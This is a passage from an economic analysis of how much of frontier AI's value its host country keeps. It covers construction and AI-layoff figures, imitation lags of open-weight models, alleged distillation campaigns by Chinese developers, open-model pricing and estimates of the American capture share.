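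If the cloud company in the earlier example had put its rack in Norway, the $1.4 million of building, power and cooling work would have counted towards Norwegian GDP. The United States would have lost that production but kept Nvidia's margin on the chips and the cloud company's profit after Norwegian tax. Since ordinary construction wages are mostly not a gain, the United States would have given up much less than the $4.5 million price.

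Norway's gain would also be small, unless it charged more for its land and electricity than they cost to provide. It might even lose if the data centre pushed up electricity prices for everyone else, although Norwegian power companies would then earn more.

Data centres in the United States also serve customers abroad. American exports of computer services, which include cloud computing, ran at an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 11% more than a year earlier. But Carpinelli and colleagues warn that a data centre's location does not show where the company records its revenue or profit, because companies choose the prices their subsidiaries charge one another.

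### Construction jobs and AI layoffs

Goldman Sachs estimates that American construction jobs exposed to data centres have risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction as a whole. It also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. As Lichtenberg explains, the two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs.

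The construction figure is an estimate of how far employment has risen above its normal trend, not a count of people hired, and the work ends when the buildings are complete. The layoff figure counts only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it leaves out workers whom companies never hired and jobs they left unfilled when someone quit. It may also include workers who would have lost their jobs anyway, since a company may prefer to blame AI rather than admit that sales are weak.

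Goldman also estimated in June 2026 that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. At that rate, the losses would cancel out all 319,000 construction jobs in 29 months.

Layoffs have also been uneven. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. A quarter of American workplaces now use AI. Outside manufacturing, industries that use it more have had weaker job growth, but that does not prove that AI was the cause. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Goldman described the effects in August as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers.

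### Which pay counts as a gain?

Even an accurate count of jobs would not show how much the country gains, because only the pay above what each worker would otherwise earn counts as a gain. If an electrician earns $90,000 a year on a data centre site and could earn $75,000 building warehouses, the gain is $15,000. If that were typical, 319,000 construction jobs would be worth about $4.8 billion a year. If the electrician would otherwise have been out of work, nearly all of the $90,000 would count.

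Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers displaced by AI take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most. Using invented pay figures as an illustration, 208,000 people who each went five weeks without pay at $1,500 a week would lose about $1.6 billion in total. If each of them earned $10,000 a year less for the next ten years, they would lose about $21 billion. The example shows why the number of layoffs matters less than what happens to people afterwards.

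The employer's saving partly offsets the worker's loss. When an American company replaces a call centre in Manila with an AI model, the saving stays in the United States while workers in the Philippines lose their wages. This raises the host country's share of the worldwide net gain, partly at the expense of people abroad.

Construction jobs and layoffs depend little on where AI developers have their headquarters. Data centres create construction jobs wherever they are built, and a bank can replace staff with a foreign model as easily as with an American one.

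### Permanent jobs at data centres and developers

Data centres need few people once they are running. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack costs $25,000 a year to maintain, plus $40,000 a year in other costs, excluding electricity and networking. If all $65,000 went on wages, it would pay for perhaps one worker for every one or two racks, or one permanent job for every $4.5 million to $9 million of investment. The real number is probably lower, since some of the money must go on parts and insurance.

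Developers employ few people too, but pay them far more. Anthropic's 5,300 staff would gain $4.4 billion a year if all the stock they received in the first half of 2026 was rent and the pace continued. That is about as much as the 319,000 construction workers gain in the example above. Unlike the construction workers' gain, most of this depends on hosting the developer, because research jobs tend to be near its headquarters.

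The iPod had a similar pattern. Linden, Dedrick and Kraemer found in *Innovation and Job Creation in a Global Economy* that in 2006 it supported nearly twice as many jobs abroad as in the United States, but that American workers earned more than twice as much in total as workers abroad because Apple kept most of its research and head-office work at home. The average American job therefore paid about four times as much as the average job abroad.

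### Foreign-born researchers and overseas offices

Many of the people who earn these salaries in the United States grew up elsewhere. In 2022, 38% of top-tier AI researchers (the top 20%) at American institutions came from China and 37% from the United States, according to *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?*, an article by the Washington think tank ITIF. The United States employed 42% of the world's top-tier AI researchers that year, down from 59% in 2019. The data predate most of the AI boom, so these figures may have changed.

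National accounts assign income by where people live, not by nationality. A researcher who moves from Shanghai to San Francisco generally becomes an American resident after a year. If she earns $400,000 there and could have earned $150,000 in Shanghai, her gain of $250,000 counts as American, but any money she sends to her parents in China leaves the United States.

People who already lived in the United States gain much less from her move. They receive the tax she pays and whatever her work is worth beyond her salary, but not the salary itself. A government that cared only about existing residents would therefore value hosting less than the capture share suggests. The difference is probably smaller than the share of foreign-born researchers implies, because many of them arrived as students and have lived there for years.

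When a developer hires people abroad, any rent in their pay goes to the country where they live. Google DeepMind's London staff are the main example, and their pay may be worth more to Britain than the tax on DeepMind's profits. Suppose again that DeepMind spends £1 billion on research and pays £20 million in British corporation tax. If £600 million of that spending went to staff in Britain, and a quarter of their pay was rent, British residents would gain £150 million, more than seven times the tax.

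## How quickly do imitation, distillation and open models erode the host's earnings?

Developers' shareholders and staff can earn rents only while customers have nowhere else to get an equally good model. Once a rival catches up, customers can bargain, and prices fall towards the cost of providing the service. The imitation lag is the time between a leading model's release and the release of a rival model of about equal ability. A simple formula gives the value of a lead:

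**extra profit = yearly sales × extra margin × lag in years**

The extra margin is the part of each dollar of sales that the developer would lose if a rival offered the same thing. Suppose a developer sells $40 billion a year and its lead gives it an extra margin of 40%. If rivals need six months to catch up, the lead is worth $40 billion × 0.4 × 0.5, or $8 billion. If they need three months, it is worth $4 billion. A model that cost $5 billion to develop would pay for itself with a six-month lead but not with a three-month lead.

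A developer can renew its lead by releasing better models. If rivals take three months to match each model and the developer releases a better one every six months, it is ahead for half the year and earns an extra $8 billion a year. If it releases a better one every three months, it is always ahead and earns an extra $16 billion a year, even though its rivals are never more than three months behind.

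The formula treats a lead as all or nothing, but some customers leave before a rival catches up, because a slightly worse model is good enough for them, and others stay long afterwards.

### Why inventors often lose out to imitators

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece (1986) asked why inventors often earn less than the companies that copy them. He argued that who profits depends on how easily rivals can copy the invention and on who owns the "complementary assets" needed to sell it, such as factories, sales teams and repair services. When copying is easy, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets that are scarce.

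One of Teece's examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI brought to market in the early 1970s. American hospitals needed training and maintenance as well as the machine, and companies such as General Electric already provided these. EMI lost its lead in the American market within six years and had left the business after eight. The scanner was invented in Britain, but much of the later profit went to the United States.

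In AI, the scarce complementary assets are chips, data centres and relationships with business customers. Teece's argument implies that if every developer's models were equally good, profits would move to the owners of those assets. Many of those owners are American, so the United States could keep a good part of the profits even if Anthropic and OpenAI lost their lead. Nvidia's very high profits suggest that some of this shift has already happened.

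Copying used to be slow and expensive. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) found that imitators of 48 new products spent about 65% as much as the innovator on average and took about 70% as long. Rivals copied about 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Information spread faster. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals usually knew in detail how a new product worked within about a year.

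AI developers catch up faster than this, and possibly more cheaply. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with perhaps a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for o1, the model R1 imitated, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI calls its estimate for o1 speculative. The estimates for both models exclude earlier experiments, which often cost more than the final training run.

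### How long is the lag?

Most estimates compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of how far China is behind the United States.

Using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a closed model had first scored as high as each open-weight model. The Chinese start-up Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach that score. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days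 behind when it came out on 1 December.

Using an index that combines the results of many tests, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly longer than the three months it had found in October 2025. The lag is longer for some skills. Barry puts it at six to seven months for finding and exploiting security flaws in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and a British government institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on tests with public questions and tests with secret ones.

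| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release (Raschka) | November 2026 | 2 months |
| Amazon Ergo at release (Raschka) | December 2026 | 6 months |
| General ability, average (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber ability (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Public tests (LessWrong) | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private tests (LessWrong) | 2026 | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that some developers train their models to do well on the public ones. For a company with unusual work, the followers may therefore be further behind than their public test scores imply.

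The estimated lag also depends on the index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts the lag for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 at 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's main index but 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's. In the hypothetical example above, a lead of 1.5 months would be worth $2 billion and a lead of five months $6.7 billion.

All these figures measure how long a follower took to match an earlier leader, but an investor would rather know how long today's leader will stay ahead. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot and its Chinese rival Z.ai would each match Anthropic's Mythos Preview almost nine months after its April release. Moonshot may have done so in about seven months. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released then, outscored Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about level with Mythos Preview, although the scores come from different indexes.

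Raschka notes that developers may also have stronger models they have not released. The gap in ability would then be longer than the measured lag, but a model earns nothing from customers until they can use it.

A single developer's lead is often shorter than any of these figures because its closest rival is another American company. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol 30 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Competition between the two companies limits what either can charge, even if every Chinese model is far behind.

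A lag of a few months is extremely short compared with other industries. Nordhaus assumed that an innovator's advantage erodes by 20% a year, so it lasts about five years on average. If an AI developer's advantage lasts four months on average, the erosion rate is 3 a year instead of 0.2. Even if the developer captured the entire benefit at first, its share over the model's lifetime would be 0.07/3.07, or 2.3%, under Nordhaus's formula, which is about the same as his estimate for the average innovation. If it captured half at first, its share would be only 1.1%.

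### How fast do prices fall?

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that in November 2022 it cost $20 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) to use a model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. By October 2024 the price had fallen by more than 99%, to 7 cents. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists findings from 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, and that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year.

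Much of this fall comes from better chips and more efficient models, which reduce developers' costs as well as their prices. A developer whose cost falls from $6 to 60 cents per million tokens can cut its price from $10 to $1 and keep its 40% margin. It then earns as much as before if customers use ten times as many tokens. Imitation hurts the developer only to the extent that it pushes the price down faster than the cost falls.

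Customers also keep moving to newer models, so the average price they pay falls more slowly than the price of any given level of ability. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which the cost of a task collapses once an open model can do it, while many users keep paying for the best closed model because it can do something new.

### What distillation copies

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) so that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities. A developer sends a large number of questions or tasks to a strong teacher model, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that developers can also use the teacher to grade the student's work or to remove errors from its training data.

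Distillation is common and often uncontroversial. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, objects to distillation only when the original model's owner has not authorized it.

DeepSeek trained several smaller models on answers from R1, and the scores Epoch AI collected for them give some idea of how much a student model can learn.

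| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics test (MATH) | Science test (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest model distilled from R1 did well in mathematics, but its science score was less than half of R1's. Distillation passes on a particular way of solving problems better than it passes on broad knowledge, which a small model has less room to store.

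A developer that distills another company's model doesn't get that model's parameters, its training methods or the computers that run it. Epoch AI notes that models usually develop strong reasoning through large amounts of trial and error, so the developer still has to build and run its own training exercises. Anthropic says the original model's safeguards against misuse don't carry over.

### What American developers allege

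In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not offer in China. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for only 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

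In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September the estimates were much higher. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
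|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

Anthropic also alleged that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax secretly ran a service reselling access to American models. It alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the replies for training, and that Moonshot gave Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using Kimi.

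OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In July its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of widespread distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). By then, American security agencies had made similar accusations against six Chinese companies.

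China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the United States of a double standard, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June, according to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, which also quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who saw the allegations as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors.

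The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, and Anthropic agrees. The dispute is about fake accounts and breach of contract. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in making the accusations, and outsiders cannot check the account records behind them. Still, Chinese developers probably did collect answers on a large scale, since several American companies have separately described similar campaigns and Anthropic's description is detailed. It is much less certain how much their models improved as a result.

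### How much of the catch-up does distillation explain?

If the allegations are correct, Chinese developers have collected enough data for distillation to make a difference. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would contain 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, according to an estimate that CNAS cites. Distilling R1 into smaller models takes only about 4 billion tokens.

Nobody has measured the effect of distillation on a frontier model. CNAS explains that a proper test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the matter either. Chinese models do better in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, but this could be because developers distilled the skills that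 were easiest to copy or, equally, because they spent their limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

CNAS argues that these companies would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation did not work. That is a fair argument that distillation has some benefit, but it doesn't establish how much, because a campaign that cost little would be worthwhile even if it improved a model only slightly.

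Epoch AI tried to estimate how much distillation helps a developer keep up with rivals that have ten times its computing power. Anthropic, for example, spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. From the available experiments, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad ability with several times less computing power, but doubts that the saving is as much as tenfold.

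Published research helps the followers too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But leading developers also read their rivals' papers and can easily study open-weight models. Chinese researchers have made important advances of their own, such as DeepSeek's methods for cutting the memory and computing power that models need.

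Talent is unlikely to explain why the gap has stayed so small. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for lower living costs in China, and most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there. China has many excellent researchers, but American developers probably have stronger teams.

Computing power matters more. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier in 2024. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek or Moonshot, and its example suggests that a well-funded follower can stay close. Following is also easier than leading, as scaling01 points out, because the leader has already shown which directions work.

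Distillation is therefore probably an important cause of China's catch-up but not the only one. Its cost to American developers depends on how much it shortens the lag. In the invented case, if distillation cut the lag from six months to four, the developer would lose about $2.7 billion of extra profit on each model.

A developer can protect itself from copying by not releasing its best model to the public. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use. But the developer then loses sales to everyone else, which can cost it more than the copying would. Better safeguards may cost less. According to Anthropic, Zhipu stopped trying to copy Claude Fable's cyber skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's model.

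### Who uses open-weight models, and what do they save?

Chinese open-weight models are popular well beyond China. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Models from Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than those from American developers. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because a company may download a model once and run it for thousands of customers, and some people download models they never use.

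In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens, although they cost six times as much as open ones on average and were only modestly better. Some customers paid for a closed model even when an open one was both cheaper and better on standard tests. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving those customers to the better open model would cut average prices by more than 70%, and that customers across the whole market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025.

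That estimate is probably too high. It extends the behaviour of OpenRouter's customers to everyone, though they may be unusually willing to try different models. Epoch AI notes that Chinese models rank among the most popular on OpenRouter, but that most people who use Claude do so elsewhere. The estimate also assumes that test scores measure what customers care about, but a bank may pay more for reliability, legal protection or a supplier it trusts.

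The price gap has also narrowed for the best open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the top open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's main index and cost 60% as much. Another comparison put an open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. These prices are per token, but scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 needs more tokens than American models to solve the same problem. A model that costs 60% as much per token but uses 50% more tokens saves the customer only 10%.

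Savings are much larger on simple work. A company that sorts a million invoices a month, for example, has little reason to pay for a model that can also do research mathematics. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. Krikorian is hardly neutral, since Mozilla promotes open software, but the same article quotes a software executive who had seen open-weight use surge because the leading models were too expensive. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive, automated work.

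### Why have the leaders kept growing?

Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were nearly four times those for all of 2025, while open-weight models stayed only a few months behind. This suggests that imitation does not quickly destroy the value of a lead.

Frequent releases partly explain this. A month after Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, Anthropic was already selling Claude Fable 5.2, which scored well above it. A small difference in ability can also be worth a lot to a customer. Mozilla found that open models were about four months behind closed models in handling tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, a model that reliably completes one more eight-hour task saves $800, which would pay for a lot of computing.

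Demand for tokens also appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A rival whose data centres are full cannot take many customers by charging less, because it has no spare chips to serve them.

This shortage is most severe in China, which had less than a fifth of the United States' high-end AI computing capacity by Haag's estimate. Moonshot could not serve all of Anthropic's customers even if they wanted to switch. Open weights partly solve this problem, because an American or European company can run Kimi on chips it rents locally. But it must still pay the market price for those chips, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs a lot of them.

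The figures show that customers don't leave as soon as a rival reaches the same score, but growing revenue does not prove that imitation is harmless. Anthropic might have charged more without close followers, and its suppliers may be receiving much of the money to be made from a lead in AI.

### When does a price cut cost the host country?

A price cut shifts money from the developer to its customers. When an American developer cuts its prices, that money stays in the United States if the customer is American but goes abroad if the customer is, for example, German.

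Let *D* be the total price cut in dollars, *h* the share of sales to customers at home, and *k* the share of the developer's profit that the host country keeps through tax and its own shareholders. If customers buy the same amount as before,

**change in the host country's gain = *D* × (*h* − *k*)**

For a company that is 20% foreign-owned and pays 21% tax, *k* is 84%. The table shows the effect of a $10 billion price cut on the company's host country.

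| Share of sales at home | Gain to home customers | Loss to home owners and government | Net effect on the host country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $9.0 billion | $8.4 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| Two-thirds | $6.7 billion | $8.4 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| 20% | $2.0 billion | $8.4 billion | −$6.4 billion |

The middle row matches Anthropic's 2025 sales. On those figures, a price war that cost American developers $10 billion would cost the United States less than $2 billion. The loss would be smaller if lower prices led people to use AI more, because the extra use would benefit American customers too. But if developers' foreign sales grow faster than their American sales, each price cut will cost the country more.

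Britain, by contrast, would lose almost nothing in dividends if AI prices fell, because it keeps only about 3% of the profit that Google DeepMind earns for shareholders. British customers would also pay less for AI from every developer.

Switching to an open model also saves real resources if the model is cheaper to run. Suppose an American company pays Anthropic $1 million a year for work that uses $500,000 of chips and electricity. It then switches to an equally good Chinese model on Amazon's cloud, for which Amazon charges $300,000 and spends $250,000 on running the model. The customer saves $700,000, Anthropic loses its $500,000 margin and Amazon earns $50,000. Ignoring foreign shareholders, the United States is $250,000 better off, the same amount by which running costs fell. If the customer were German, the switch would leave the United States $450,000 worse off and Germany $700,000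 better off.

### What China gains by giving models away

In both versions of this example, the Chinese developer earns nothing. If a developer publishes its weights for free, other companies can sell access to the model and keep the revenue. The example is realistic because, according to CNAS, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot on their cloud services.

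The developer may still be better off releasing the model than keeping it closed. Moonshot has few spare chips, and many foreign companies would hesitate to send their data to a server in China, so Moonshot gives up few foreign sales by releasing its weights. The release makes the company well known, which helps it recruit researchers, raise money and sell its own hosted service. Outside programmers also find faults and build tools for the model without pay.

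Alibaba has more to gain from giving its models away because it owns a large cloud business. In Teece's terms, it gives away the part that rivals can copy and earns money from a complementary asset. If a Chinese retailer adopts a free Qwen model and rents servers from Alibaba to run it, Alibaba profits from the servers. But as its models improve, Alibaba loses more sales by giving them away. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases, and Meta had considered the same change.

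China as a whole gains in ways that no single company does. Chinese businesses can use strong models cheaply, even though Anthropic does not sell to them. Chinese developers can learn from one another's models, so an advance at DeepSeek soon helps Moonshot and Alibaba. After DeepSeek released R1, several others published their own weights, including Baidu, which had favoured closed models.

But most of the benefit to foreign users stays abroad. If companies outside China save $10 billion a year by running Chinese models on American chips, China receives almost none of those savings. So open release can raise the worldwide gain from AI while lowering China's share of it. It also lowers the prices American developers can charge, which weakens China's competitors but does not in itself make anyone in China richer.

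## What share does the host country keep in total, and could it rise?

The United States probably keeps about half of the worldwide gain from the frontier AI that its companies build. The share could be as low as a quarter or as high as two-thirds, because nobody has measured some of the largest parts of the gain. No published study estimates this share, so the figures below are an original estimate.

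### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimate puts numbers into the accounting identity for models from American developers. It describes a typical year in the near future rather than 2026, when developers made almost no profit. The worldwide gain is 100 units, as in the invented example, but the assumptions are now based on evidence where there is any.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
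| Assumed: part of the gain that goes to users | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| Assumed: American share of users' surplus | 25% | 45% | 60% |
| Assumed: foreign ownership of developers | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| Assumed: US tax on developers' profit | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| Assumed: American share of worker and supplier rents | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Units to American users | 23.8 | 33.8 | 30.0 |
| Units to American shareholders and government | 1.8 | 9.8 | 22.0 |
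| Units to American workers and suppliers | 1.0 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Capture share | 27% | 50% | 67% |

In all three cases, half of what producers receive is developers' profit and half is the rents of workers and suppliers. Spillovers and foreign taxes count as zero.

Evidence on the users' share conflicts. Nordhaus's figures for past innovations would give users about 98%. But Nvidia, SK hynix and TSMC earned combined operating profits at an annual rate of $669 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while consumers worldwide gained perhaps $370 billion to $550 billion a year from AI. Even with a generous allowance for business users' gains, users would receive little more than half. That comparison overstates the producers' share, because chips sold in 2026 will serve users for about five years and the three companies also sell products unrelated to AI. The middle figure of 75% is a compromise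 between the two estimates.

In the middle case, Americans receive 40% of consumers' surplus and 60% of businesses' surplus, and consumers' surplus makes up three-quarters of the total. In the low case, every consumer counts equally, wherever they live, and businesses have little weight. In the high case, Americans receive 55% of consumers' surplus and 65% of businesses' surplus, and the two count equally. Foreign ownership is set at 25% in the middle case because foreigners own about 20% of Anthropic but probably closer to a third of Google and Meta.

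### Which assumption matters most?

The next table starts from the middle case and moves one assumption at a time to its value in the low or high case.

| Assumption | Capture share at the low-case value | At the high-case value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of users' surplus | 34.8% | 61.1% | 26.3 points |
| Part of the gain that goes to users | 46.0% | 54.7% | 8.7 points |
| American share of worker and supplier rents | 48.6% | 51.1% | 2.5 points |
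| Foreign ownership of developers | 49.3% | 50.9% | 1.6 points |
| US tax on developers' profit | 49.6% | 50.0% | 0.5 points |

Where the users live matters about three times as much as how the gain splits between users and producers. Ownership and tax, which are much easier to look up, hardly matter. A short formula explains the pattern. Let *q* be the users' part of the gain, *h* the American share of users' surplus and *m* the American share of what producers receive. Then

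**capture share = *q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × *m***

In the middle case, *h* is 45% and *m* is 64%, so each unit of value that moves from users to producers adds only 0.19 units to the American total. If *h* were 60%, the split between users and producers would barely affect that total. If *h* were 25%, lowering the users' part from 95% to 50% would raise the capture share from 27% to 45%.

The capture share also depends on how income is divided among producers. It would be 46% if all of that income went to workers and suppliers, as nearly all of it did in 2026, and 53% if it all went to developers as profit.

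Several parts of the estimate have no good measure, including foreign consumers' surplus, businesses' surplus and the rents in researchers' pay. Spillovers could be larger than everything in the table, for example if AI leads to cheap new medicines that help patients who have never used a chatbot. Adding 50 units of spillovers, a quarter of them in the United States, would lower the capture share to 42%.

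Most of the 50 units do not depend on hosting. The gain from hosting is probably close to the 10 units that go to shareholders and the government, plus whatever rent American researchers earn.

### What do cross-country projections measure?

Published projections mostly ask how much richer countries will become by using AI. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, started with an assumed productivity gain in a benchmark country and scaled it for each region:

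**productivity gain = benchmark gain × relative exposure × relative preparedness × access**

Exposure is the share of jobs that AI is likely to affect. Preparedness covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access equals 1 unless a region has trouble getting AI technology. The researchers then fed the productivity gains into a model of the world economy. The table gives their results for the more optimistic of two scenarios. The last column is each region's gain multiplied by the size of its economy.

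| Region | Share of world GDP | GDP gain after ten years | Share of the worldwide gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.1% | 5.4% | 32% |
| EU and Switzerland | 18.2% | 4.4% | 19% |
| Other advanced economies | 17.4% | 4.7% | 19% |
| China | 16.8% | 3.5% | 14% |
| All other countries | 22.6% | 2.2–3.2% | 15% |

In the pessimistic scenario, gains are about a third as large, but the American share is again 32%. This figure can serve as a rough check on the American share of users' surplus, but it is not a capture share, because nobody in the model earns a profit from selling AI or owns companies abroad. The middle case assumes that Americans receive 45% of users' surplus. Using 32% instead would lower the capture share to 40%.

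*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the OECD and Harvard, measured income per person rather than GDP. The difference matters because a country whose companies become more productive may have to cut its export prices, which passes part of the gain to foreign customers. For each industry, the study multiplied the productivity gain on a typical task (30%) by the share of tasks AI can speed up and by the expected rise in adoption over ten years. It then traced the effects through world trade.

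In scenarios modelled by Filippucci and colleagues, AI added 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year to income growth in the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg, but only about 0.03 to 0.2 points in Mexico and Colombia. The baseline rated tasks by what language models could do in 2023, so the totals are probably too low, though the ranking of countries may be more reliable. The researchers deliberately left out the production of AI and the value of the companies that make it, arguing that this is reasonable as long as competition passes the gains on to users.

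*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) combines ratings of occupations with employment statistics and finds that richer countries are more exposed to frontier AI. But exposure includes both jobs that AI may replace and jobs it may improve, so this finding is even further from measuring how much of AI's value a country keeps.

The clearest effects in national statistics so far come from selling hardware. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reported that South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat the IMF's growth forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points.

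*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models how AI developers' income crosses borders, comparing a country that owns AI, such as the United States, with one that pays a licence fee for it, such as Britain. In the model, the fee is about an eighth of the economy's output, and over time the foreign owners use it to buy about 70% of the paying country's capital.

The direction of that result is plausible, but its size comes from the assumed fee. An eighth of American GDP would be about $4 trillion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter sales were running at $68 billion a year, or 0.2% of GDP. Wossnig says the results depend on the model's assumptions and does not offer them as forecasts.

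### Does using AI matter more than building it?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries pull ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy over decades, rather than by inventing it or dominating the industry that makes it. He argues that the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because it trained many ordinary engineers who could put machines to use. It did so even though Germany had a stronger chemical industry and more celebrated scientists.

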